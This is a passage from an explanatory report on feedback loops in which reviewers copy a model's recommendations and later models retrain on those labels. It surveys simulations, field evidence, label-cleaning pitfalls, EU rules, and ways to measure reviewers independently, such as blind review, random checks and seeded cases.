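3. The office stores "refused" as the caseworker's decision, with no note of whether the caseworker reached it independently.
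4. The next model learns from this label that applicants like her don't qualify.
5. The office tests the new model on past decisions that it kept out of the training data. Those decisions contain the same mistake, so the new model gains a mark for repeating it.
6. The new model recommends refusing the next applicant like her.

Developers normally test a model on held-back cases to check whether it has merely memorised its training data. That test can't reveal this loop, because the held-back labels come from the same reviewers, who saw the same recommendations.

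Scoring reviewers on agreement also changes the kind of mistake in the labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 180 of the 880 wrong decisions before scoring were the reviewers' own mistakes, whereas all 950 wrong decisions afterwards repeated the model's errors. If the reviewers' own mistakes are random, they may have little effect on a new model trained on the labels, because most similar cases are labelled correctly. The new model is much more likely to learn errors that follow a pattern, as a model's errors usually do.

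### How far the error grows

A simple calculation, invented for illustration, shows how copying affects accuracy over many rounds of retraining. Let *e* be the current model's error rate and *s* the share of labels that reviewers copied from it. Reviewers reached the other labels independently, with an error rate of *h*. Each round also adds some new error, *d*, because the cases have changed since the office collected its labels. Then

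*next model's error = s·e + (1 − s)·h + d*

If *s*, *h* and *d* stay the same, the error eventually settles at

*h + d ÷ (1 − s)*

The table assumes that *h* is 5%, *d* is 1% and the first model has an error rate of 6%. The last column shows how often the model matches the stored decisions once its error rate has settled, if decisions are yes-or-no and the model's errors are independent of the errors in the uncopied labels.

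| Labels copied (*s*) | Error after 5 retrainings | After 20 | Settles at | Agreement with stored decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 90% |
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 94% |
| 90% | 9.7% | 13.9% | 15% | 98% |
| 95% | 10.3% | 18.2% | 25% | 99% |

An office that tracked agreement would get almost no warning that its model was getting worse. If its reviewers went from copying none of their decisions from the model to copying 95% of them, agreement would immediately rise from about 90% to 99.5%. Over the following rounds, agreement would fall by less than one percentage point while the model's error rate rose from 6% to 25%.

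The damage also takes time to appear. After five retrainings, the error rate is barely higher when reviewers copy 95% of labels than when they copy 90%, although the eventual error rates are ten points apart. If reviewers copy every label, each new model is a copy of the last one, and the error rate rises by a point per round, as it would without retraining.

This calculation assumes that a new model makes errors at the same rate as its labels, that the office trains only on the latest round of decisions, and that new errors never cancel old ones. It also fails when nearly all labels are copies, giving an impossible error rate of 105% when 99% of them are. Real models can make fewer errors than the calculation predicts by averaging out scattered mistakes, or more by applying a wrong label to cases that only resemble the original.

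The copied share is not the agreement rate either, because reviewers also match the model when they reach its answer independently.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a loop of this kind using the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays between 1996 and 2019. In the simulation, a model predicts which patients will die. When it wrongly predicts a death, a doctor who trusts it gives the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital records the death accurately, but the next model learns from that record that such patients can't survive.

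The researchers tracked the false positive rate, which is how often the model predicts death for patients who would have lived. They initially set it at 20%. When doctors always followed the model, the rate kept rising as the researchers updated the model. After each update, they reset the model's cut-off to bring the rate back to 20% on the accumulated records. But those records now listed some avoidable deaths as unavoidable, so the true rate was higher.

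In one version, the model's AUC hardly changed while its false positive rate rose. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, and that ranking stayed much the same even as more survivors scored above the cut-off. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

Retraining could be worse than leaving the model alone. A model trained on the 1996 and 1997 records and never updated did worse than one updated every year with uncorrupted labels, but better than one updated with labels that its own predictions had altered. In the simple calculation above, retraining on copied labels was no worse than not retraining. The retrained models in the simulation probably did worse because each false label also raised the predicted risk of similar patients, which produced more false labels.

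Doctors who followed the model only some of the time slowed the rise considerably. Adam and colleagues also tried having doctors trust the model less as its false positive rate increased, which helped with one type of model but not another.

Adam, Chang and colleagues used similar hospital data, along with income and credit-risk records, in a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). They define error amplification as a model getting worse because its predictions have corrupted the data used to update it. Most of their simulations assume the worst case, in which every false positive becomes the recorded label.

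In one comparison, two models corrupted about the same number of labels in the first update. The first had a false positive rate of 10%, and nobody corrected its errors. The second had a rate of 20%, but people corrected a random half of its errors. The second model deteriorated less. A stricter cut-off removes only borderline errors, whereas random corrections also fix errors the model makes with high confidence. Real reviewers don't catch errors at random, so their corrections may help less than random ones. But an agreement score discourages them from correcting the model.

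The 2022 paper has some practical results too:

- When the initial false positive rate was 20%, a complex neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, because it could fit the false labels more closely. With clean labels and enough data, the complex network was the better of the two.
- Frequent updates did no extra harm if the developers kept all the old data. If they discarded old data as new data arrived, frequent updates were worse.
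- Hospitals often test a model in a "silent trial", in which it makes predictions that clinicians don't see. Such a trial can't reveal error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions.

One model can also influence the data used to train another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions. In one scenario, researchers introduced a model that predicts kidney injury and then built another to predict deaths. If doctors act on the kidney warnings, they may change which patients die, so the mortality model is trained on records that the kidney model has influenced.

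The 2020 paper suggests detecting a loop by comparing data from before and after a model goes into use. In the benefits office, this would mean checking what share of all refusals the model had recommended. If that share suddenly rises when reviewers start seeing the recommendations, they are probably following the model. The share is a kind of agreement rate, and here a rise is a warning sign.

### Test scores that improve on their own

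*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a model whose test score improves because its users copy it. The model estimates house prices from a well-known Boston dataset. Each simulated user either ignores the estimate and pays the original price or chooses a price close to the estimate. These new prices gradually replace the old ones, and the model retrains at regular intervals, each time with a quarter of the current data held back for testing.

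When most users followed the estimates closely, the model's R² on the held-back data rose towards 1. R² is the share of the variation in prices that a model accounts for, so 1 means perfect prediction. The score rose because the test prices had moved towards the model's estimates, not because the model had learned more about houses. A simple linear model that started with a lower score overtook a more sophisticated one after several rounds. When fewer than half of users followed the estimates, the score sometimes stopped short of 1 or fell.

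Khritankov suggests running a simple baseline model alongside the main one. The baseline's performance shouldn't improve over time, so if it does, the data may be drifting towards the predictions.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treat the process more generally. They follow the distribution of a model's measured errors from one round to the next and prove conditions under which it shrinks to a spike at zero or spreads out indefinitely. Developers normally hope to see the spike, but it can also appear when users copy the model, because the recorded answers change to match the predictions.

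### When feedback stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, ask when a model can go on learning partly from its own output without getting much more biased. Suppose a newly trained model's predictions are never more biased than its training labels by more than δ, and a share *s* of the new labels in every round comes from the model. They prove that the total increase in bias, however many rounds follow, cannot exceed

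*δ ÷ (1 − s)*

The formula uses counts of labels instead of a share, but it is equivalent to *d* ÷ (1 − *s*) in the simple calculation. If the model supplies 80% of new labels, the limit on the bias is five times δ, and at 95% it is 20 times. It is reassuring that the bias has a limit at all, but if δ is large, the limit is too high to be useful.

A model can add bias even when it has learned its data well. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but the pictures don't show which. A model that always picks the more likely answer labels every woman a nurse. If those labels enter the next training set, the share of women labeled as nurses grows. A model that labels a random two-thirds as nurses would keep the proportions right. Random labeling may work for photographs, but a benefits office can't choose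 at random which of its similar applicants to pay.

In one experiment, half of a large set of small images showed dogs. When the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points after 90 rounds, and its accuracy by 1.6 points. When it supplied 50%, the increases were 0.3 and 2.4 points. Accuracy improved because the training set had grown tenfold, and a developer might well accept the small rise in dog labels in exchange for that improvement.

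Another experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking, chosen because people had labelled around 70% of the participants as female. The first model labelled 90% as female, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Having people supply half the new labels hardly helped, because the model added so much bias each time it learned from them.

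### Evidence from systems in use

Published cases of this loop in working systems are few. The best evidence from a real market concerns Zillow, an American property website that displays an automated estimate of each home's value, the Zestimate. Buyers and sellers see the estimate, and Zillow's algorithm learns from the prices they agree on. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, measured both parts of this process:

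- When Zillow changed its algorithm and a home's displayed estimate rose by $10,000, the expected sale price rose by about $1,500, a reliance of 15%.
- When a home sold for $10,000 more, the estimates for about 25 similar homes nearby rose by $2,000 or more.

So each part of the loop exists, but Malik and Manzoor didn't observe it running for many rounds and used a theoretical model instead. In the model, the algorithm underestimates its own error and displays too narrow a range around its estimate. People then rely on it more, which brings sale prices closer to its estimates and makes it look even more accurate. In the extreme case, sale prices lose all connection with what buyers would otherwise have paid. Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that their data don't confirm this.

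The effect may be small at the level of reliance they measured. A reliance of 15% isn't quite the same as copying 15% of labels, but if we use it for *s* in the simple calculation, the error settles at 6.2% instead of 6%. Their worrying result requires reliance to grow well beyond 15%. Reviewers who accept 95% or more of a model's recommendations may already rely on it much more than home sellers do.

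The benefits office's labels count its model's errors as correct. A study of a hospital model found a related problem, in which the labels count correct warnings as errors. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since 2020 to warn staff when a patient on a ward is likely to deteriorate. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the deterioration, the warning looks wrong in the record. A new model trained on that record may learn not to warn about similar patients.

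*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 consecutive real CHARTwatch alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the deteriorations, agreed with another 30 alerts, and disagreed with 34. The researchers used these findings to simulate retraining the model. Each simulated retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

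*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a model is repeatedly retrained on outcomes its own risk scores have influenced, the scores may settle at values that predict their own effect, or may swing between two values. Scores can swing when patients with high scores get treatment and stay well, so the next model gives similar patients low scores. Those patients then get no treatment and fall ill, and the scores go back up.

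RealPage's software may also be in a feedback loop, since the U.S. Department of Justice says it learns from executed leases and many landlords follow its recommended rents. This is an inference, and the Department has not measured it. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google's researchers began watermarking their translation model's output before anyone had documented harm, because they feared the model was learning from its own translations online.

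Field cases may be lacking partly because a loop is hard to document from ordinary records. An organisation would need independently established answers for several generations of its model, and most organisations that train on reviewed decisions do so because they don't have those answers.

### Deleting labels that disagree with a model

Developers can make the problem worse while trying to clean their data. Some labels in any large set are wrong, and checking them all by hand is expensive, so developers use a model to find labels that look doubtful. They then delete, change, or give less weight to those labels.

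A well-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2021). It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer divides the labelled cases into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others, so that no case's label influences its own prediction.
2. For each possible answer, the developer takes the cases with that label and averages the probability that the model gives to that answer. This average becomes the threshold for the answer.
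3. If the model's probability for a different answer reaches that answer's threshold, the method flags the label as a likely mistake.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistaken label depends only on the true answer, not on the details of the case. This assumption can hold if clerks type "refuse" for "pay" more often than the reverse, but not if they do so more often for self-employed applicants than for others. Typing slips may well meet this condition, but mistakes copied from a model usually don't, because a model tends to go wrong on particular kinds of case.

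Suppose an office has 100 very similar applications from self-employed people. Its stored decisions refuse 95 and pay five, so a new model gives each applicant a 95% probability of refusal. If the threshold for refusal is 90%, confident learning flags the five payments. Two different histories could produce these labels:

| | Nobody qualifies | Everybody qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| The 95 refusals | Correct | Errors copied from the old model |
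| The five payments | Typing slips | Corrections by reviewers |
| Effect of deleting the payments | Removes all the noise | Removes all the right answers |

The labels are identical in the two columns, so no method that uses only the applications and the labels can determine which history is true. In the history where everybody qualifies, if reviewers had corrected 30 of the refusals instead of five, the model's probability of refusal would have been about 70%, which is below the threshold, and the corrections would have been kept. Scoring reviewers on agreement, which cut their catch rate from 30% to 5% in the 10,000-case example, can therefore make the remaining corrections look more like noise.

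Chatbot developers filter people's preferences in a similar way. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they choose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), train several reward models and use their scores to judge how reliable each choice is. A choice looks doubtful if the models on average score the rejected answer higher. Filtering out such choices can remove mistakes by tired or careless people. But if most people prefer a fluent answer that contains a factual error, the reward models will learn the same preference, and the filter may discard the choices of the few who checked the facts.

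An office could filter its data more simply by deleting every override, but the next model would then have no correctly labelled examples of the cases its predecessor got wrong. In the 10,000-case example before scoring, deletion would remove 300 corrections and 180 mistakes. The share of wrong labels would fall from 8.8% to 7.4%. But the model got 1,000 cases wrong, and the 700 left in the data would all have the wrong label. Replacing the overrides with the model's answers would be worse, because 10% of the labels would then be wrong.

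Filtering by agreement is easier to justify when overrides are mostly mistakes, as they seem to have been among the hiring managers and most of the bail judges discussed earlier, or when errors are random. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) gives conditions under which a model improves by learning from its own predictions instead of its original labels. This can work because the predictions follow the overall pattern in the data, so they may be more accurate than labels with random errors. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) reports that models retrained on a selection of their own predictions, with a step to correct doubtful labels, generally did better on new data than models that were never updated.

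Adam and colleagues (2022) tested whether filters can find errors that a model has introduced into the labels. One filter dropped cases on which the model had low confidence, and two others estimated whether each case helped or harmed the model's performance. On the income data, all three found random errors better than chance but were worse at finding errors that came from the model. On the credit data, none found the model's errors better than chance.

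A much cruder remedy worked best on the hospital data. The researchers discarded every new case in which the model had predicted death, whether or not the prediction was right. The benefits office could discard every case in which its model recommended refusal. This is close to the opposite of deleting overrides, because it removes the labels that the model could have influenced and keeps the rest. The office would also lose many correct refusals and all the reviewers' corrections of wrong ones. The remedy works best when only one kind of recommendation can corrupt the labels, as the hospital simulations assumed. If reviewers also copy wrong recommendations to pay, those errors would stay in the data.

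### Model collapse and the supply of independent labels

"Model collapse" usually refers to what happens when models learn from text or other data that earlier models generated, though people sometimes use the term for any harm from training on a model's output. Shumailov and colleagues studied this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Each generation under-represents rare examples, so the next sees fewer of them, and eventually the output loses much of its variety.

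The benefits office still receives real applications, including unusual ones, from real people, and only the answers attached to them are copied from a model. The data can therefore stay as varied as ever while one kind of applicant keeps getting the wrong label. Checking that the training data still include plenty of self-employed people would detect one form of collapse, but it wouldn't show whether the office had treated those people correctly.

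Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with a small language model falls somewhere between the two. People wrote the opening of each sentence, and the model completed most of the new sentences. When the model always searched for the most probable completion, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, a sign of repetitive text. When it chose randomly among probable completions, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

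The main reply to fears of model collapse is that developers can avoid it by keeping enough real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that errors build up when generated data replace the original data, but stay within a limit when developers add generated data to the original. The same reply applies to copied labels, and the results above largely support it. Both formulas have a finite limit as long as some labels are independent, and Adam and colleagues found that keeping the original data made frequent updates less harmful.

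The amount of independent data needed depends on how quickly the cases change. In the simple calculation with *h* at 5%, if each round adds one percentage point of new error, at least 20% of labels must be independent to keep the error rate at or below 10%. If each round adds two points, at least 40% must be independent. The photographs of cooking and other activities show that even 50% may not help much when the model adds a large bias at every step.

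Labels from before the office had a model are independent of it, but the office can't rely on them alone, because they become less useful as rules and applicants change. Earlier researchers had recommended retraining hospital models on only the most recent year of data, so that the models could adapt quickly to changes such as a new records system. Adam and colleagues (2020) found that this was one of the worst ways to update a model that had influenced its training labels.

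If 500 of the office's 10,000 stored decisions are independent, it could also train on those 500 alone or give them extra weight. A model trained on only 500 cases may make more errors for lack of data, so the office would have to weigh that risk against the risk of training on decisions that aren't independent. Either option requires knowing which 500 they are, and the stored recommendations and decisions don't show that. Overrides are an unreliable guide because selecting only them would include every correction but leave out the cases in which a careful reviewer agreed with the model.

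### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act partly addresses this risk. It applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)", and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

A biased recommendation that a reviewer accepts and the model later learns from seems to fit this description. The Act doesn't say how much independent data a developer needs or how to test for a loop. It is less clear whether the duty covers an office that replaces its model each year with a newly trained one, since each version might stay fixed while in use. A lawyer could argue that such a system doesn't "continue to learn", although the copied errors would spread in the same way.

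The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

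## Measuring reviewers against something other than the model

An office needs correct answers that don't come from its model, both to retrain the model safely and to find out how well its reviewers perform. It can get them from people who haven't seen the model's recommendation, from investigators, from cases whose answers it already knows, or from what happens later. If it has none of these, it can try to work out who is right from the pattern of disagreements.

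### Blind review and second readers

In a blind review, the reviewer may see the model's recommendation after she records her own decision, and may then change that decision. If the office keeps both decisions, as the experiments on AI advice did, it can count how often she changed her answer after seeing the recommendation. If someone later establishes the correct answer, the office can also check whether the changes were for the better.

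*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the tool shows them a language model's, with the differences highlighted. The researchers demonstrate the tool on a simulated review of one academic paper but don't test whether it helps reviewers make better decisions.

The main drawback is time, since the reviewer has to work through every file without the model's recommendation. An office can limit this by hiding the recommendation on only a random tenth of cases. A reviewer may also give a careless first answer if she knows that the model's answer will appear a moment later. Never showing her the recommendation on those cases prevents that, but then she makes no second decision to compare with the first.

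Hiding the model's recommendation in some cases also provides a baseline for the agreement rate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analyses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to require cash bail from people after an arrest. The judges saw a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases. Their decisions matched it 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they didn't, so seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than six percentage points.

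A blind decision can still be wrong, so the office needs something to check it against. One option is a second reader, who decides the same file without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose each reader is right on 90% of yes-or-no files and their errors are independent. Two readers will agree on 82% of files. If a third reader settles the rest, the panel will be right on 97.2% of all files.

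Such a panel needs an average of 2.18 extra readings per file. The reviewer being assessed can't sit on it, because her own answer would then be part of the standard. The panel will also do worse than these figures if its members make the same errors.

### Random checks and how many cases they need

In a random check, the office draws from all finished cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the model. An investigator then determines the right answer without seeing the recommendation, preferably from facts outside the file. Because the sample includes agreements, the office can estimate the model's accuracy, the reviewer's accuracy, and both the rates *a* and *b*. The federal inspectors drew their 250 random cases only from insurance denials, so they could find wrong denials but not wrong approvals.

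This is difficult because missed errors are rare among agreements. In the caseworker's month, she missed an error in eight of her 179 agreements, or about one in 22. If the model were right 99% of the time and her two rates stayed the same, the figure would be about one in 236.

As with shared errors, only the cases that the model got wrong are informative about a catch rate. To estimate *b* to within a margin *E*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

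*n = 1.96² × b(1 − b) ÷ E²*

model errors. It doesn't know *b* in advance, so it should assume 50%, which gives the largest answer. For a margin of ten percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96. To find that many errors, it has to check about *n* ÷ (1 − *m*) random cases for each reviewer:

| Model accuracy | Cases for a margin of 10 points | Cases for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
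| 80% | 480 | 1,920 |
| 90% | 960 | 3,840 |
| 99% | 9,600 | 38,400 |

The caseworker decides 200 files a month, so she would take nearly five months to decide 960 files and four years to decide 9,600. If each investigation took an hour, checking 9,600 files would take one investigator more than five years. Even then, if the measured catch rate were 60%, the true rate could still be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

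Agreement scores appeal to managers largely because they cost almost nothing, cover every case, and give a figure for each reviewer every month. Their practical advantage over independent measures grows as the model improves, because the model's errors become harder to find.

The caseworker is only 1.5 points more accurate than her model. About 30 random cases would be enough to estimate her overall accuracy, *R*, to within ten points, but estimating it to within 1.5 points would take about 1,330.

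An office can investigate fewer cases by pooling its reviewers. A single sample of 960 cases would give the whole team's catch rate, which shows whether review is working but not which reviewers are good at it. The office can also check suspicious cases more often, such as those where a second model disagrees with the decision. If it investigates half of those and one in 20 of the rest, each error it finds in the first group counts as two and each error in the second counts as 20. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every case has a known chance of selection, but a single error found by chance in the second group can change it a lot.

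### Seeded cases in airport screening

With seeded cases, the office doesn't have to search for the model's rare errors. It prepares 96 files with known answers, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and slips them into a reviewer's queue. The margin of error is ten points whether the model is right 90% or 99% of the time. The office can also give the same files to every reviewer, whereas random checks on 20 reviewers would take 19,200 investigations with the less accurate model and 192,000 with the better one.

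Airports have long used this method. Real bombs almost never turn up in passengers' bags, so nobody could measure a security screener's catch rate by waiting for them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system reveals whether it had added a weapon to that image.

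Under European Union (2023) rules, the system may not warn screeners that a planted image is coming, and it must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. If a system shows a recording of a whole bag instead of adding a weapon to the image of a real bag, airports must take reasonable steps to ensure that a screener doesn't see the same image twice within 12 months.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. To find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones, they measured the reliability of screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a first indication. If the score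 has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

| Reliability | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

In the last half-year, the requirement rose to 728 planted images because the average detection rate approached 90%, which left less room for screeners to differ. No screener saw that many, and the average screener saw 345 in six months. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images.

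The figure of 93 images serves a different purpose from the similar figure of 96 in the earlier calculation. With 96 seeded errors, an office can estimate one reviewer's catch rate to within ten points. This holds even if all its reviewers are equally good, in which case no number of cases would let the office rank them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended pooling results over time and using a large, representative library of images.

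### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

Reviewers may catch seeded errors at a different rate from real ones. Airports can test this because they also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues compared nearly 1,200 such tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found planted images more often than real items, so a 90% score doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats. Planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many prohibited items get through.

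Covert tests couldn't replace the planted images, because each screener faced only two or three covert tests in four years. Buser and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Mitroff and others that found a moderate link between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

Some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images. After correcting for how they had picked the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. These problems affected 65% of images with a weapon added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with one added to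 a bag.

The raters knew that every image contained a planted item and had just received an hour's training in what to look for, so they probably noticed more flaws than they would at work. But Riz à Porta and colleagues point out a more serious danger than inflated scores, which is that screeners may learn to search for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

Text has the same problem. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) is a set of 5,000 messages for testing software that spots private facts people reveal by accident. In one example, the writer asks for a cold fridge, a juice box by the bed and a list of carbohydrates, which together suggest diabetes. The researchers choose and check the clues first, then have a language model write the message around them. In a trial of 200 messages, 78% of those written this way passed a quality check, compared with 55.5% of those written in a single step. The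 researchers also plant two to four harmless decoys in each message, so that a detector that has only learned to recognise planted text will flag the decoys too.

A benefits office could copy the decoys by matching each odd payslip it plants where the model's recommendation is wrong with equally odd but harmless payslips where the recommendation is right. It needs seeded cases with right recommendations anyway, because a reviewer who overrides everything would have a perfect catch rate, and only these cases would show that she also overrides right recommendations. The airport study had no equivalent, because screeners stop many bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles, and the system's counts didn't separate those stops from false alarms.

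The office could also seed its queue with real past errors. These look authentic, but they may be easier to catch than errors nobody has noticed, since somebody has already caught them. Invented errors are biased too, because they include only the kinds of mistake someone thought to invent. An office can look for both problems by comparing its team's catch rate on seeded cases with the rate from a pooled random check.

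The method is slower in an office than at an airport. The airport planted an image in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a caseworker with 200 files a month would see about six seeded cases a month and take almost a year and a half to reach 96. More frequent seeding would be faster, but it may also raise the share of errors she catches, because people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. That can be a benefit, and airports plant images partly to keep screeners alert, but the measured rate may not hold once the seeding stops.

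### Later outcomes and selective labels

Sometimes reviewers can be scored against what happens later, such as whether a defendant comes to court. But the reviewers' own decisions determine which outcomes people see. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A judge who detains a hundred harmless people will seem to have made no mistakes with them, because the outcomes can only reveal mistakes about people she released.

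The problem is milder for the benefits office. An investigator can still find out whether a refused applicant qualified, whereas no one can find out what a detained man would have done if released.

Judges see things that the record leaves out. Of two men with identical records, a judge may detain the one who threatened a witness in the courtroom. Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded history is a shortcut that ignores this information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this situation. Unless one assumes that nothing outside the record both affects the judge's choice and predicts behaviour, the data give only a range for an algorithm's performance.

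Random assignment of cases allows a better approach. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to a strict judge and another 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict judge releases 600, and 60 of them commit misconduct. The lenient judge releases 800, and 120 of them do. The two groups are alike on average, so if the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, her extra 200 releases account for the extra 60 cases of misconduct. The misconduct rate among defendants whom only the lenient judge would release is therefore 30%.

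This provides an estimate of what some of the strict judge's detained defendants would have done if released. It doesn't cover the 200 people in each group whom neither judge would release. It also depends on the assumption about the lenient judge, which fails if the two judges worry about different kinds of defendant. The large bail study discussed earlier used nearly random assignment of this sort to estimate how an algorithm would have performed.

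### Randomising the recommendation

The Dane County experiment instead randomised the cases in which each judge saw the recommendation. The team, which includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, first analysed the experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The 2024 paper uses a simpler method that needs fewer assumptions.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. She can release someone who then commits misconduct, or require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first is visible. But because chance decides which cases come with a recommendation, both halves contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. Each of those people either gets released or has to post bail. So if the recommendation raises the number of correct releases, it must reduce unnecessary bail by the same number. In symbols,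 with 1 for cases with a recommendation and 0 for cases without,

*unnecessary bail₁ − unnecessary bail₀ = correct releases₀ − correct releases₁*

The right-hand side contains only things that people can observe. These invented figures show how it works:

| Per 1,000 cases | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, behaved well | 560 | 590 |
| Released, committed misconduct | 140 | 130 |
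| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

With the recommendation, judges make ten fewer wrong releases and 30 more correct ones, so they impose unnecessary bail on 30 fewer people. Their error rate falls by four percentage points. The office therefore knows that the recommendation helped, although these figures don't show whether the error rate fell from 24% to 20% or from 40% to 36%.

In the real experiment, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judges' error rate. Their data were interim, and they present the results as an illustration of the method. Still, agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points, so a manager who saw only an agreement score would have reported an improvement despite no detectable gain in accuracy.

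The same data can partly show how the tool would have done alone. Among the cases without a recommendation, judges released 195 people for whom the tool would have recommended cash bail, and the outcomes show whether the judge or the tool was right. In another 89 cases, judges required bail when the tool would have recommended release, and we don't know which was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range covering every possible outcome in those cases. They still found that the tool would have imposed much more unnecessary bail than the judges did. When they counted only new violent crime as misconduct, the tool also made more mistakes overall.

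This seems to contradict the earlier bail study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm. The studies differ in place and tool, and also in how they compare the two. The earlier study held the release rate equal. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges working without it required bail in 25%, so part of the tool's poor result comes from recommending bail more often.

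The method has two limits for an office that wants to assess its staff. It measures the effect of the recommendation across a group of cases, and scoring each reviewer would require far more cases. It also counts a bail decision as correct whenever the person would have committed misconduct if released without bail, even if bail wouldn't have prevented the misconduct. The team's earlier method separates people whom bail would stop from people who would commit misconduct either way, but it requires stronger assumptions.

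### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Statisticians have also found ways to estimate judges' accuracy when nobody knows the truth. They treat the right answer to each case as a hidden category, or latent class, and estimate the error rates that would best explain the pattern of agreement between several judges. A method Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 starts with a guess at each right answer, for example from a majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate each judge's error rates, revises the guesses by giving more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

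A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, do better than guessing, and are equally likely to err on either answer. Suppose also that their errors are independent once the right answer is given. If *p₁* is the first judge's accuracy and *A₁₂* is how often the first and second judges agree, then

*(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2A₂₃ − 1)*

Suppose the three judges are the office's model and two people who work blind, a reviewer and a second reader. The model and the reviewer agree on 82% of cases, and each agrees with the second reader on 74%. Without anyone checking the answers, the formula gives an accuracy of 90% for the model, 90% for the reviewer and 80% for the second reader.

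Two judges are enough if they both work on two groups of cases. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate both judges' error rates from their patterns of agreement, provided the groups contain different shares of positive cases and each judge is equally accurate in both. A benefits office might use a rich district and a poor one, although its model may well make more errors in one of them.

Both methods rest on independent errors, and a reviewer who copies the model breaks that assumption. Suppose the reviewer now sees the recommendation, copies it on some randomly chosen cases, and decides the others as she did before. Everyone's true accuracy stays the same, but the estimates change:

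| Cases on which the reviewer copies | Model | Reviewer | Second reader |
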